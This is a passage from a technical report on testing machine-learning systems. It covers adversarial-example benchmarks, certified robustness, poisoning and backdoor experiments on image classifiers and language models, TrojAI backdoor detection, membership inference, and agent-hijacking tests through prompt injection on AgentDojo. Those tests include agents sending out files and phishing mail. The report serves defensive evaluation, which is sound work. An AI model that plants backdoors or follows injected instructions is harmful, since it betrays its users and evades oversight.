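where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the model's three highest scores. With scores of 200, 50 and 10, it is −150/190, or −0.79. If the model's scores were a hundred times smaller, it would still be −0.79, so an overconfident model can't flatten it. The third attack looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients, which makes it a useful check for masking.

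Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from published papers. For all but one, accuracy was lower than the developers had reported, and for 13 it was more than 10 percentage points lower. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that a different kind of attack gave matching estimates, which is some evidence that AutoAttack's figures are close to the truth for ordinary adversarially trained models.

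They can be far off for unusual defences. AutoAttack left k-Winners-Take-All, the model in the earlier example, with 18.5% accuracy, but the tailored attack reduced it to 0.16%. The two groups may have tested slightly different versions, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. AutoAttack's separate results contained a warning, because the black-box Square Attack left 20% accuracy while the best white-box attack left 32%. A report should therefore give the result of each of the four attacks as well as the combined result.

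Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test. It searches only within limits on the size of a change, such as L∞ and L2, so it can't test stickers, and it doesn't try to get past a separate detector. Its special loss function also needs a third score, so it can't be used on a classifier with two labels. Some people also shorten the test to save time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used 40 steps instead of 100 and left out one attack, which raised measured accuracy by about half a percentage point. That is harmless when every model gets the same shortened test, but it could reverse a close comparison with figures from another study.

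### The same attack from different libraries

Two testers who both report "Auto-PGD, 8/255" may have run attacks of very different strength. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six public libraries and the inventors' own code. All were run on five CIFAR-10 models, and a smaller selection on four ImageNet models. Each attack could make at most 2,000 queries per picture, counting both output and gradient calculations.

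They scored each attack by its "optimality", which measures how close it came to the best result from all the attacks together. For every picture, they took the smallest successful change that any attack had found, and used these to draw the lowest known curve of accuracy against epsilon. The score is

(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

where ρ is clean accuracy, ε₀ is the budget at which the best curve reaches zero, A is the area under this attack's curve and A* is the area under the best one. If ρ is 0.9, ε₀ is 10, A is 4.5 and A* is 3, the score is (9 − 4.5)/(9 − 3), or 75%. An attack that always finds the smallest known change scores 100%.

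On the CIFAR-10 models, Auto-PGD scored 97.5% for L∞ with its inventors' code and 77.5% with the version in ART. For L1, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, the scores were 90.9% and 26%. The main difference was that ART by default started the attack from five random points and the original from one, so ART's version used up its queries before trying smaller budgets. The cap on queries explains part of the gap, and a tester with plenty of computing time might lose much less by using ART's version.

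The inventors' own code isn't always the best choice either. On ImageNet with L∞, it scored 39.1%, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 97%. The original used the usual loss function by default, and AdvLib used the one that resists masking. Cinà and colleagues also found bugs that made some attacks crash. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, they warn that a model certified with a weak attack may still be easy to fool, and advise testers to audit an implementation before relying on it.

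This matters for anyone whose Dioptra plugin wraps a single library. If the department's plugin calls Auto-PGD from ART with the default settings, Dioptra can reproduce the result, and another city with the same plugin should get about the same number. Both numbers could be too high for the same reason, so their agreement would show that the test is reproducible but not that it is valid.

The department can reduce this risk with fairly little work. It should set the number of steps, the number of random starts and the loss function in the entrypoint instead of leaving them to the library. It can then write a second function that calls the same attack from another library, and run both on 100 pictures. If one fools the model on 30 pictures and the other on 45, the tester should find out why before starting the full run. The department should also try the plugin on a robust model with a published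 AutoAttack score. The PyTorch digit example tests the loading and counting steps well, but it can't show whether a stronger attack is working properly.

### Certified robustness

An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a mathematical proof can give a lower bound. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the model labels correctly and for which a proof shows that no change within the budget can alter the label. Croce and Hein's results include an MNIST model with a certified accuracy of 93.32% at an L∞ budget of 0.3. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%. If the proof is correct, the model's true robust accuracy on those test pictures is between the two figures, and no future attack within that budget can take it below 93.32%.

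There are two main ways to verify a network directly. Exact methods determine whether any permitted change alters the label, but they require so much calculation that, as of 2019, they had not worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal values. Conservative methods track the range each value could take. If two pixels are 0.4 and 0.5 and each can change by 0.1, their sum must be between 0.7 and 1.1. The software calculates these ranges through every layer. If the lowest possible score for "stop" is still above the highest possible score for every other label, the software certifies the picture. The ranges usually grow wider than necessary, so the method may fail to certify a picture that is safe.

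Randomized smoothing works on much larger networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any classifier into a new one that takes a vote. The new classifier makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and returns the most common label. No change to the original picture with an L2 distance below R can alter the winner, where

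R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p_A is the probability of the most common label and p_B is that of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.99 and p_B is 0.01, then R is 0.25 × 4.65, or 1.16. With the same noise, R falls to 0.42 if p_A is 0.8 and p_B is 0.2.

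The proof depends on how much the noisy copies of two similar pictures overlap. If an attacker moves the picture by an L2 distance of 1.0, many of its noisy copies could equally have come from the original, and the classifier labels those as before. In the 99% example, even the worst possible classifier would give the original label to about 63% of the copies, which is still a majority. At a distance of 1.16, that worst-case share falls to 50%, and the guarantee no longer holds.

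Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network. The tester estimates it from a sample of noisy copies and uses a lower confidence bound, so the certificate has a small probability of being wrong, which the tester chooses. Even if every copy gets the same label, the tester can't set p_A to 1, because R would then be infinite.

The noise also makes ordinary pictures harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues report these results on ImageNet:

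| Noise (σ) | Clean accuracy | L2 radius | Certified accuracy at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

For comparison, the standard ImageNet model that Athalye and colleagues used classified 78% of ordinary pictures correctly. These figures are from 2019, but the basic difficulty remains. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), certified radii are typically smaller than changes people can't see, and the extra computation is substantial.

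For road signs, the radius is a bigger problem than the accuracy. An L2 distance of 1.0 lets an attacker change one colour value by the full range, or 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255. The square patch in the earlier calculation had a distance of 39, so a certificate at 1.0 gives the department almost no information about such a sticker. The certificate also applies only to the pictures in the test and only to the smoothed classifier, so the vendor would have to install that classifier.

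### Whether testing is getting easier

Testing image classifiers has become easier in some ways, since a tester can run AutoAttack in an afternoon and look up which implementations are strong. But *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) still describes robustness tests as particularly sensitive to the attack's settings and implementation.

Language models are harder to test. *Position* (2025) argues that their security problems are less clearly defined and that results are hard to reproduce, because companies keep updating models that outsiders can reach only online. Adaptive attacks still work on them, and *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites a study that bypassed 12 defences. But outsiders may test fewer of these defences. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts more than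 50 published defences that adaptive attacks bypassed in earlier research, but doubts that the pattern will continue for language models, because attacking them takes much more time and computing power.

AI may reduce the work of designing adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate them. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave the job to AI agents. One agent broke 75% of the defences that resembled homework exercises but only 13% of those from real research code, while a stronger language model broke 21% of the real ones. AI models have improved so much since those March 2025 results that today's figures are probably much higher. The department could give an agent the vendor's code and ask it to break the defence. It wouldn't have to trust the agent's reasoning, because it could run any attack the agent found and see whether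 the label changed. If the agent found nothing, the department would still have only an upper bound on the system's robustness.

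## Testing for poisoned training data, backdoors and leaks of training data

The tests so far measure how easily an attacker can mislead a finished classifier. "Testing for poisoning" can mean two things. In the first, the tester poisons a training set on purpose, trains a model on it and measures the damage, which shows how much tampering the training process can tolerate. In the second, the tester checks someone else's finished model for a backdoor. A vendor with an easily poisoned process may still have used clean data, so the department can't substitute one test for the other.

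### Poisoning a training set on purpose

The vendor has to run this test itself or hand over its training data and code. For the backdoor with the yellow square, the tester would:

1. Set aside some test pictures that nobody has tampered with.
2. Copy the training set, add the square to a chosen share of the pictures and change their labels to "speed limit".
3. Train a new model on the altered set with the vendor's usual settings.
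4. Measure clean accuracy on the untouched test pictures.
5. Add the square to test pictures of other signs and measure the attack success rate, which here is the share that the model labels "speed limit".

Step 5 leaves out real speed limit signs because the model should label them as speed limit signs anyway. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test pictures show speed limit signs. If the tester put the square on all 1,000, a perfect model with no backdoor would have an attack success rate of 10%.

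The tester repeats this with different shares of poisoned data, including 0%, and plots clean accuracy and attack success against the share. The 0% run measures how many misreadings the square causes without poisoning, since it may hide part of a sign. Suppose clean accuracy stays at 98% throughout, while attack success is 1% with no poison, 6% with 0.1% of the pictures poisoned and 95% with 1% poisoned. The process can then cope with one poisoned picture in 1,000, but not with one in 100. Testing five shares with three random seeds each would mean training 15 models, a grid that Dioptra can manage. NIST lists poisoning among the attacks that motivated the platform.

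The same experiment can test how well the vendor cleans its data. The tester adds the poisoned pictures before the cleaning and counts how many remain afterwards. According to Vassilev and colleagues, cleaning works better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data than when the attack is stealthy, so the test should also include small shares of poisoned pictures.

### Why accuracy tests miss backdoors

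An ordinary accuracy test catches availability poisoning but not a backdoor. In an early availability attack on spam filters, researchers created spam emails containing long runs of words from legitimate messages. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and began blocking legitimate mail. Testing the filter on a normal mailbox would have revealed the false alarms.

A backdoored classifier can have a clean accuracy of 98% and an attack success rate of 95%, because ordinary test pictures don't contain the trigger. The test is even less reliable if the vendor takes the test set from the same poisoned purchase. Suppose 1% of the test pictures are stop signs with a yellow square and the label "speed limit". The backdoored model gives them that label and scores about 98%. A clean model labels them as stop signs, but the test counts those answers as errors, so the clean model scores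 about 97% and the vendor would pick the backdoored one. The department should test with pictures from a different source.

### How much poisoned data a large language model needs

Researchers usually state the amount of poison as a share of the training data, which suggests that attackers need more poison for larger training sets. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, then had the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes).

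They measured success by the increase in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, when the trigger was added to a prompt. An increase above 50 meant the text was visibly damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 by the end of training at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. A tester who found the 0.0035% on the small model and assumed the large one needed the same share would estimate that an attacker needed about 5,400 documents, more than 20 times the actual number. A report on a poisoning test should therefore give the number of poisoned examples as well as their share.

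Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German, and again when they fine-tuned an existing chat model (trained it further on a smaller dataset) to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. In these experiments they also measured "near-trigger accuracy", the share of inputs with a similar but different phrase on which the model behaves normally. This measure would also be useful for the road signs, because a backdoor that responds to any yellow object is easier to find by accident than one that needs an exact square.

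The evidence is strongest for a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The rule may not hold for image classifiers, which weren't part of the study. Further training on clean data slowly reduced attack success in the language-switching models, at a rate that depended on how the team had mixed in the poison. But Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning and safety training. If a company fine-tunes a model before using it, the tester should measure attack success before and after the fine-tuning.

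### TrojAI and the search for planted backdoors

The department has only the finished classifier, so it faces the second job. The largest public test of ways to do this is TrojAI, a US research programme that called backdoors "trojans". Vassilev and colleagues credit it to NIST and DARPA, the US military's research agency. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), names the sponsor as IARPA, the equivalent agency for the intelligence services. IARPA announced the programme in 2019 and started it in 2020. NIST built most of the test models and ran the tests with several other laboratories.

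The organizers trained 19,264 models during the programme and planted backdoors in about half. For each round, they released some of the models and disclosed which ones had backdoors, so that research teams could develop detectors. The teams then sent their detectors to NIST, which ran them on machines with no internet connection, using models the teams had never seen. The detectors had to give a probability that each model contained a backdoor.

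Teams could submit about every 12 hours, so they might have gradually tuned their detectors to the hidden test set. Most rounds had another set of models, the holdout set, to check for this. In the first round, several teams also met the target on the holdout models, according to *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020), a message from NIST's test team.

NIST first scored detectors by cross-entropy, the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. Answering 50% every time scores 0.69, and the target in the early rounds was half that. This measure penalizes confident mistakes severely. A detector that gives a clean model a 99% chance of having a backdoor scores 4.6 on that model, compared with 2.3 for a 90% chance. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid such penalties, so NIST switched to the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC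 is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Reese and colleagues report results in 17 rounds for trigger inversion, arguably the programme's most successful method. The detector searches for a small change that makes the model give the same wrong answer on many inputs. For the road signs, it would look for the smallest patch that turns other signs into "stop", then do the same for "speed limit" and every other label. If one label needs a much smaller patch than the rest, the model may have a backdoor. The table gives the best AUC from the three teams using this method:

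| Round | Models in test set | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Image classification, August 2020 | 144 | 0.91 |
| Image classification, December 2020 | 288 | 0.92 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 |
| Sentiment of text, March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
| Sentiment of text, April 2021 | 480 | 0.94 |
| Finding names in text, May 2021 | 384 | 0.92 |
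| Question answering, September 2021 | 360 | 0.92 |
| Language summary round, January 2022 | 420 | 0.92 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 216 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 238 | 1.00 |
| Game-playing agents, August 2023 | 296 | 1.00 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 |
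| Network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

The other main method, weight analysis, looks for unusual patterns in the model's parameters without running it. It works best on small models and when the tester has similar models for comparison. It also suits models fine-tuned from a known original, because the tester can examine what changed. The department's vendor trained its classifier from scratch, so trigger inversion is the better choice.

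The September 2022 round is closest to the department's problem because its models classified street signs, and some of the triggers were small coloured shapes on the signs. The 0.86 in the table is only for trigger inversion. In the same round, one team's 19 detectors had an average AUC of 0.96.

The perfect score on large language models comes from only 12 test models. If six had backdoors and a detector found all six, the 95% Wilson interval for its detection rate would still run from 61% to 100%. There is more evidence for BAIT, one of the winning detectors. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence will usually finish it once given the first word, so BAIT tries each word in the model's vocabulary as the start of a response to many unrelated prompts and checks whether the model keeps continuing with the same text. Its developers reported an average AUC of 0.98 in tests on 125 models,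 most of which they had fine-tuned themselves. BAIT would probably miss a backdoor that doesn't produce a fixed sentence, such as one that makes a model write insecure code.

A detector with an AUC above 0.9 can also raise mostly false alarms if few of the models it screens have backdoors. Suppose it catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In TrojAI, where about half the models had backdoors, about 90% of its alarms would be correct. If a company used it to screen 100,000 free models, of which 100 had backdoors, it would catch 90 of them but also flag 9,990 clean models, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

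### Why the results may not carry over to an unknown backdoor

The TrojAI teams knew roughly what they were looking for, because each round came with example models and a description of the triggers. NIST took detectors from three image rounds in 2020 and 2021 and ran each on the models from the other two. Many detectors did well on their own round and poorly on the others, although one team's detectors became more general over time. All three rounds used image classification models and took place within about seven months of each other, so an unknown attacker's backdoor could easily differ more from the known examples than the rounds did from each other.

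Detection accuracy also depended on the type of trigger. In the September 2022 round, some triggers were Instagram filters, which change the colours of the whole picture. Accuracy dropped by more than 20% on backdoored models without a filter trigger. Trigger inversion generally assumes a small, consistent trigger, but an attacker could use something that occurs naturally, such as a red car in the background, and change only the labels of the pictures that contain one.

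The organizers mostly used backdoors that worked nearly every time. In the April 2024 language model round, every trigger had to succeed in more than 95% of attempts. Reese and colleagues describe a follow-up test in which the four detectors that had scored perfectly were run on 12 models with weaker backdoors. The detectors' results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, weaker backdoors made little difference, reducing AUC by a median of less than 0.05. The language model result is worrying because an attacker who can try a trigger many times may be satisfied with a 30% success rate, but 12 models are too few to show how common the problem is.

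Clean models also have weaknesses that look like backdoors. In the street-sign round, researchers searched clean models for small patches that would make them misread signs. Many patches worked some of the time, but none of the small ones reached an 80% success rate after the researchers excluded those that reproduced a planted trigger. The planted triggers worked almost every time. Testers can therefore use success rates to tell strong backdoors from natural weaknesses, but this doesn't work if a backdoor's creator deliberately made it unreliable.

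The number of possible models is also very large. For the February 2021 round alone, the test team counted about 900 million combinations of the settings it could control, such as the type of trigger and the number of labels, and it had analysed about 300 models.

The department should still run a detector, because a positive result is easy to check. If the detector produces a patch that makes the model classify most stop signs as speed limit signs, the department can print the patch and test it on a real sign. If the patch works, the vehicle has a serious problem, whether someone planted the weakness or the model learned it by accident. If the detector finds nothing, the department has ruled out some simple backdoors but can't conclude that the model has none.

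### Backdoors that tests cannot find

In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no practical test will detect. One of their constructions uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The trainer adds a step that reads fine details of the input as a message and a signature, and changes the model's answer if the signature is valid. A tester who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the altered and original models give different answers.

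A tester with a full copy of the model might notice the extra step. For one restricted type of model, though, the researchers proved that even full access to the model and its training data doesn't help a tester find the backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues call these backdoors "information-theoretically" undetectable, which would mean that unlimited computing power couldn't reveal them. The proofs are weaker than that because they depend on certain cryptographic problems being too hard to solve in practice. There is no public evidence that anyone has used such a backdoor in a real attack.

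Vassilev and colleagues also cite a result closer to ordinary practice, which is that a tester can't distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without making assumptions about the attack. For example, a city might put small yellow stickers on all its speed limit signs for maintenance. A model trained on photographs from that city could learn the same rule as one poisoned by an attacker, and nothing in the model would show which had happened. This is another reason for the department to ask for records of where the photographs came from.

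A buyer can also try to remove a backdoor without first finding it. TrojAI tested this in its later rounds and scored the results by "fidelity", the fraction of attack success removed multiplied by the fraction of accuracy kept. If attack success falls from 100% to 10% and accuracy falls from 98% to 93%, fidelity is 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.85. One method scored 0.97 on image classifiers, but the best average for language models was 0.52. Removal can also damage models that never had a backdoor. In the image round, pruning parameters left such models with only 51% accuracy.

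### Membership inference as a test

Leaks of training data are a concern for the hospital that trained a classifier on scans of its cancer patients, though they matter little for the road signs. The hospital can use membership inference to measure how well an attacker could tell whose scans were in the training set.

The hospital starts with 1,000 scans from the training set (members) and 1,000 similar scans that it left out (non-members). The attack classifies each scan as one or the other. The true-positive rate is the share of members it labels correctly, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members it labels as members. Both groups should come from the same period and the same machines, because otherwise the attack might only detect differences between old and new scanners.

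The simplest attack uses a loss threshold. The loss on a scan is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct diagnosis. A probability of 99% gives a loss of 0.01, and 70% gives 0.36. Training reduces the loss on the training scans, so the attacker classifies a scan as a member if its loss is below the threshold, typically the average loss on the training set.

Using one loss threshold for all scans causes errors, because an obvious tumour has a low loss whether or not the model was trained on it. Shadow models help with this. The tester trains other models on similar data, recording which scans each one used, and then trains a classifier to recognize how models respond to scans they were trained on. This can take thousands of models. Vassilev and colleagues report that this method is about as precise as the loss threshold at low false-positive rates, despite needing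 much more computation.

LiRA, a later method, needs fewer shadow models and tests each scan separately. Suppose that models trained without a certain scan give its correct diagnosis an average score of 2, and models trained with it give an average of 5. In both groups, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the hospital's model gives the diagnosis a score of 4.5, that score is about 20 times (e³) as likely if the scan was in the training set as if it wasn't.

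### Why average accuracy hides the people at risk

Suppose attack A recognizes 10 of the hospital's 1,000 members with certainty and guesses on everyone else. It gets those 10 right, and by guessing it also gets about 495 of the other 990 members and 500 of the 1,000 non-members right. Its accuracy is about 1,005 out of 2,000, or 50.25%. Someone who saw only this figure could conclude that the model leaks almost nothing, even though the attacker knows for certain that 10 people were cancer patients.

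Attack B correctly identifies 60% of members and wrongly flags 40% of non-members. Its average accuracy of 60% makes it look much more dangerous than A, but an attacker can't be confident that anyone it flags is a member. In a city of 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom are in the training set, it would flag 600 members and 39,600 non-members, so only 1.5% of the people flagged would be members.

The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, shows the difference. Attack A scores at least 1%, because it identifies its 10 members without any false alarms. If attack B gives only yes-or-no answers, the attacker must discard most of the flags at random to reach a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which leaves a true-positive rate of 0.15%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

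This measure needs a large sample. With 1,000 non-members, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means only one scan is wrongly identified as a member, so the hospital should use at least 10,000 non-members if it has them. Two free libraries, TensorFlow Privacy and ML Privacy Meter, include membership inference attacks, and a tester could call either from a Dioptra plugin.

### Differential privacy as a ceiling

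A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is private. Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee that covers every possible attack. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains an extra person's record. A training method M is differentially private if, for any such pair and any set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here ε limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any result, and δ is a small allowance for cases that break this limit. The perturbation budget in an evasion test is also written ε, but it is unrelated. The usual training method, DP-SGD, limits how far each record can move the parameters at each step and then adds random noise.

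The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let S be all the results that would make the attacker say "member". The left side is then the true-positive rate, and the probability on the right is the false-positive rate, so

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ

If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can have a true-positive rate of at most 0.27%. If ε is 8, the formula gives 298%, so it sets no limit. Large values are still common because the noise needed for a small ε reduces accuracy. The US Census Bureau used an ε of 19.61 for its 2020 release, for which e^ε is more than 300 million. The real leakage may be far smaller than the formula allows, because ε is usually calculated by assuming the worst case at every step.

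The guarantee covers individual training records. It doesn't prevent someone from copying the model, and several studies found that it didn't stop attackers from learning general facts about the training set.

### Auditing with planted records as a floor

A privacy audit approaches the same quantity from below. The tester creates a canary, an artificial record that is unlike the others and easy to recognize, and trains some models with it and some without. An attack then tries to determine which models had the canary. Rearranging the formula gives

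ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate)

Suppose the tester trains 1,000 small models with the canary and 1,000 without. The attack correctly identifies 200 of the first group and wrongly flags 10 of the second. With δ close to zero, the estimate is ln(20%/1%), or about 3.0. Using the low end of the 95% Wilson interval for the true-positive rate and the high end for the false-positive rate reduces it to about 2.3. If the vendor claimed an ε of 2, its code or mathematics very probably contains a mistake. If it claimed 8, the claim could be correct, and the true value is probably between 2.3 and 8.

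Training 2,000 models is impractical when the models are large. Newer methods put many canaries in a single training run and adjust the calculation accordingly. The result is still a lower bound on leakage, because a weak attack produces a low estimate even when the model leaks a lot.

Canaries also work for language models that might repeat their training text. The tester could add the sentence "the access code is 481516" to the training data, then check how probable the model considers that code compared with every other six-digit number. The "exposure" of the canary is

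log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the planted code)

With a million possible codes, exposure is 19.9 if the planted code ranks first and 1 if it ranks in the middle. If it ranks first, an attacker who could see the model's probabilities would pick out the right code immediately. The tester should plant several codes, some once and some ten times, because a customer's phone number may appear in one email or in hundreds.

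## Testing language models and agents

The company with the email assistant has five attacks on its short list, but it can't test them the way the transport department tests its classifier. A program can count the classifier's errors because each road sign has one correct label, but the assistant writes free text, so someone has to decide whether an answer means the attack worked. An attacker whose first email fails can send another. The assistant can also send and forward mail, so an attack may cause damage before anyone reads the output.

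### A budget without epsilon

Researchers have no agreed measure of perturbation size for text comparable to epsilon for images. When an attacker writes an entire email, there is no original to measure changes against. Even with an original, the number of words changed would be a poor guide to the change in meaning. For example, "Pay the invoice" and "don't pay the invoice" differ by one word, while two messages with the same meaning may have no words in common.

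The company can also limit which parts of a message the attacker controls, how long the message can be, what the attacker knows about the assistant's instructions and tools, how many attempts they get, and whether they can see the result of one attempt before making the next. It should write these limits down because the success rate depends on them.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest, run by the company Gray Swan, that limited what attackers could do. Each attacker controlled a fixed part of one outside source, such as an email or a file. Attackers could see the whole conversation up to that point and knew which harmful action they had to cause, but the agent took only one turn, so they couldn't work on it over several exchanges. A real stranger would usually know much less, so the researchers call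 their results an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability within a single turn. That is reasonable as far as the attackers' knowledge goes, but a more skilled attacker with the same access could succeed more often.

### How data becomes an instruction

An agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. Suppose an employee asks an email agent to summarize the morning's mail. The agent sends the model the system prompt, the employee's request and a list of tools. The model outputs a request to open the inbox. The agent opens it, adds the text of the emails to the conversation and calls the model again. The model may then output the summary or a request to use another tool, such as the one that sends mail.

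By the second call, the company's instructions and the stranger's email are in the same sequence of tokens. Markers show where each begins, but the model has only learned in training how much weight to give the text after each marker. Nothing in its design stops a sentence in the email from influencing which tool it selects. Vassilev and colleagues attribute indirect prompt injection to this mixing of data and instructions.

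Programs can reliably prevent SQL injection, the older database flaw, by sending the command and the typed text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Current language models have no such separate channel. Developers train them to give system prompts priority over outside text, which makes a hijacking less likely but not impossible. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt exists that will trigger the behaviour. Testing is therefore more useful when it measures how often an attack works and how much effort it takes.

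### Dioptra and the public benchmarks

Dioptra offers little ready-made help for testing language models and agents. Neither NIST's release page for version 1.1.0 nor its *Dioptra Overview*, the front page of the documentation, mentions language models, prompts or agents. The company should still search the code repository for examples before writing its own plugin.

The plugin would need a function that puts a hostile email in a dummy mailbox, gives the assistant a task and returns the transcript. The entrypoint would take the email, the task and the version of the assistant as parameters. Dioptra would save each transcript as an artifact, but the company would have to write the attacks and the scoring itself.

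Vassilev and colleagues point to other resources. HarmBench and StrongREJECT are jailbreak benchmarks that measure whether a model gives harmful help to its user. The open-source programs garak and PyRIT help developers look for weaknesses in their models. AgentDojo, from researchers at ETH Zurich, is the closest match to the email assistant because it tests agents on tasks where data returned by a tool may contain an attack.

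Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* packages the AgentDojo benchmark for Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and logs each evaluation. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used AgentDojo's tasks for a contest between human attackers, with ten models and five defences.

Collections of attacks become outdated faster than collections of tasks, because developers can train their models against any public attack. Dziemian and colleagues say that existing fixed benchmarks contain outdated attacks, and that newer attacks easily get past defences reported to have an attack success rate of 0%. HarmBench and StrongREJECT probably have the same problem, because their prompts have been public since 2024. A good score on them is therefore weak evidence about new requests, though a bad score still shows that even well-known ones work. Results from garak and PyRIT depend on which attacks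 the tester loads.

### NIST's agent hijacking test

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, published a test of a leading model on AgentDojo's tasks. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name on most of its work, and NIST now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* uses "agent hijacking" to mean an indirect prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions. AgentDojo has four simulated environments: an office workspace, travel, the chat program Slack, and banking. In each scenario, the agent gets an ordinary task from its user and comes across data containing an attack designed to make it carry out a second task, called the injection task. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the injection task.

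CAISI tested Anthropic's October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models at resisting AgentDojo's standard attacks. The strongest of those attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of tasks from AgentDojo's workspace environment and measured them on other workspace tasks, so that the attacks couldn't succeed merely by fitting the examples. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which they weren't designed for.

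Both measurements used the same model. A buyer who ran AgentDojo with its standard attacks would have seen 11% and might have thought the agent reasonably safe. The attacks that reached 81% are the language model version of an adaptive attack, and that figure is only a lower limit on what a better attacker could achieve. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than two years old, so the figures aren't evidence about current models, but the method is still worth copying. The company could keep its dummy mailboxes and tasks from year to year and pay for new attacks each time.

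CAISI also spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo's standard scenarios and adding three kinds of injection task: running a program from an untrusted address, sending out a user's files in bulk, and sending personalized phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent often carried out these tasks. NIST published the code for the extended version as *AgentDojo-Inspect*, which other testers can use.

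CAISI also compared the success rate of each of five injection tasks with their average, which was 57%. One task was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to steal the user's five largest files, delete them and demand a ransom. The average counts these equally. Running a malicious script had a high success rate and could let an attacker take over the computer, while large-scale data theft succeeded less often but would do great damage. The company should therefore report its five attacks separately, because a made-up summary and a leaked mailbox cause very different harm.

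### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A language model usually picks each token at random from several likely ones, so the same email may fail on Monday and work on Tuesday. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 5% chance per attempt and 25 attempts, this is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%. The table gives some other values:

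| Chance per attempt | 5 attempts | 25 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 12% | 39% |
| 1% | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 72% | 99% |

Sending 25 emails is easy, so a success rate based on single attempts can make the assistant look much safer than it would be against an attacker who keeps trying.

The formula can also overestimate an attacker's chance of success over repeated attempts. When CAISI tried each of its attacks on the five injection tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The formula gives more than 99.9999% if the attempts are independent and each has a 57% chance of success. The chance probably varied greatly between scenarios, with some attacks working eventually and others hardly ever working however often the attacker repeated them. For example, the average would be 80% if four of the five tasks always succeeded within 25 attempts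 and the fifth never did.

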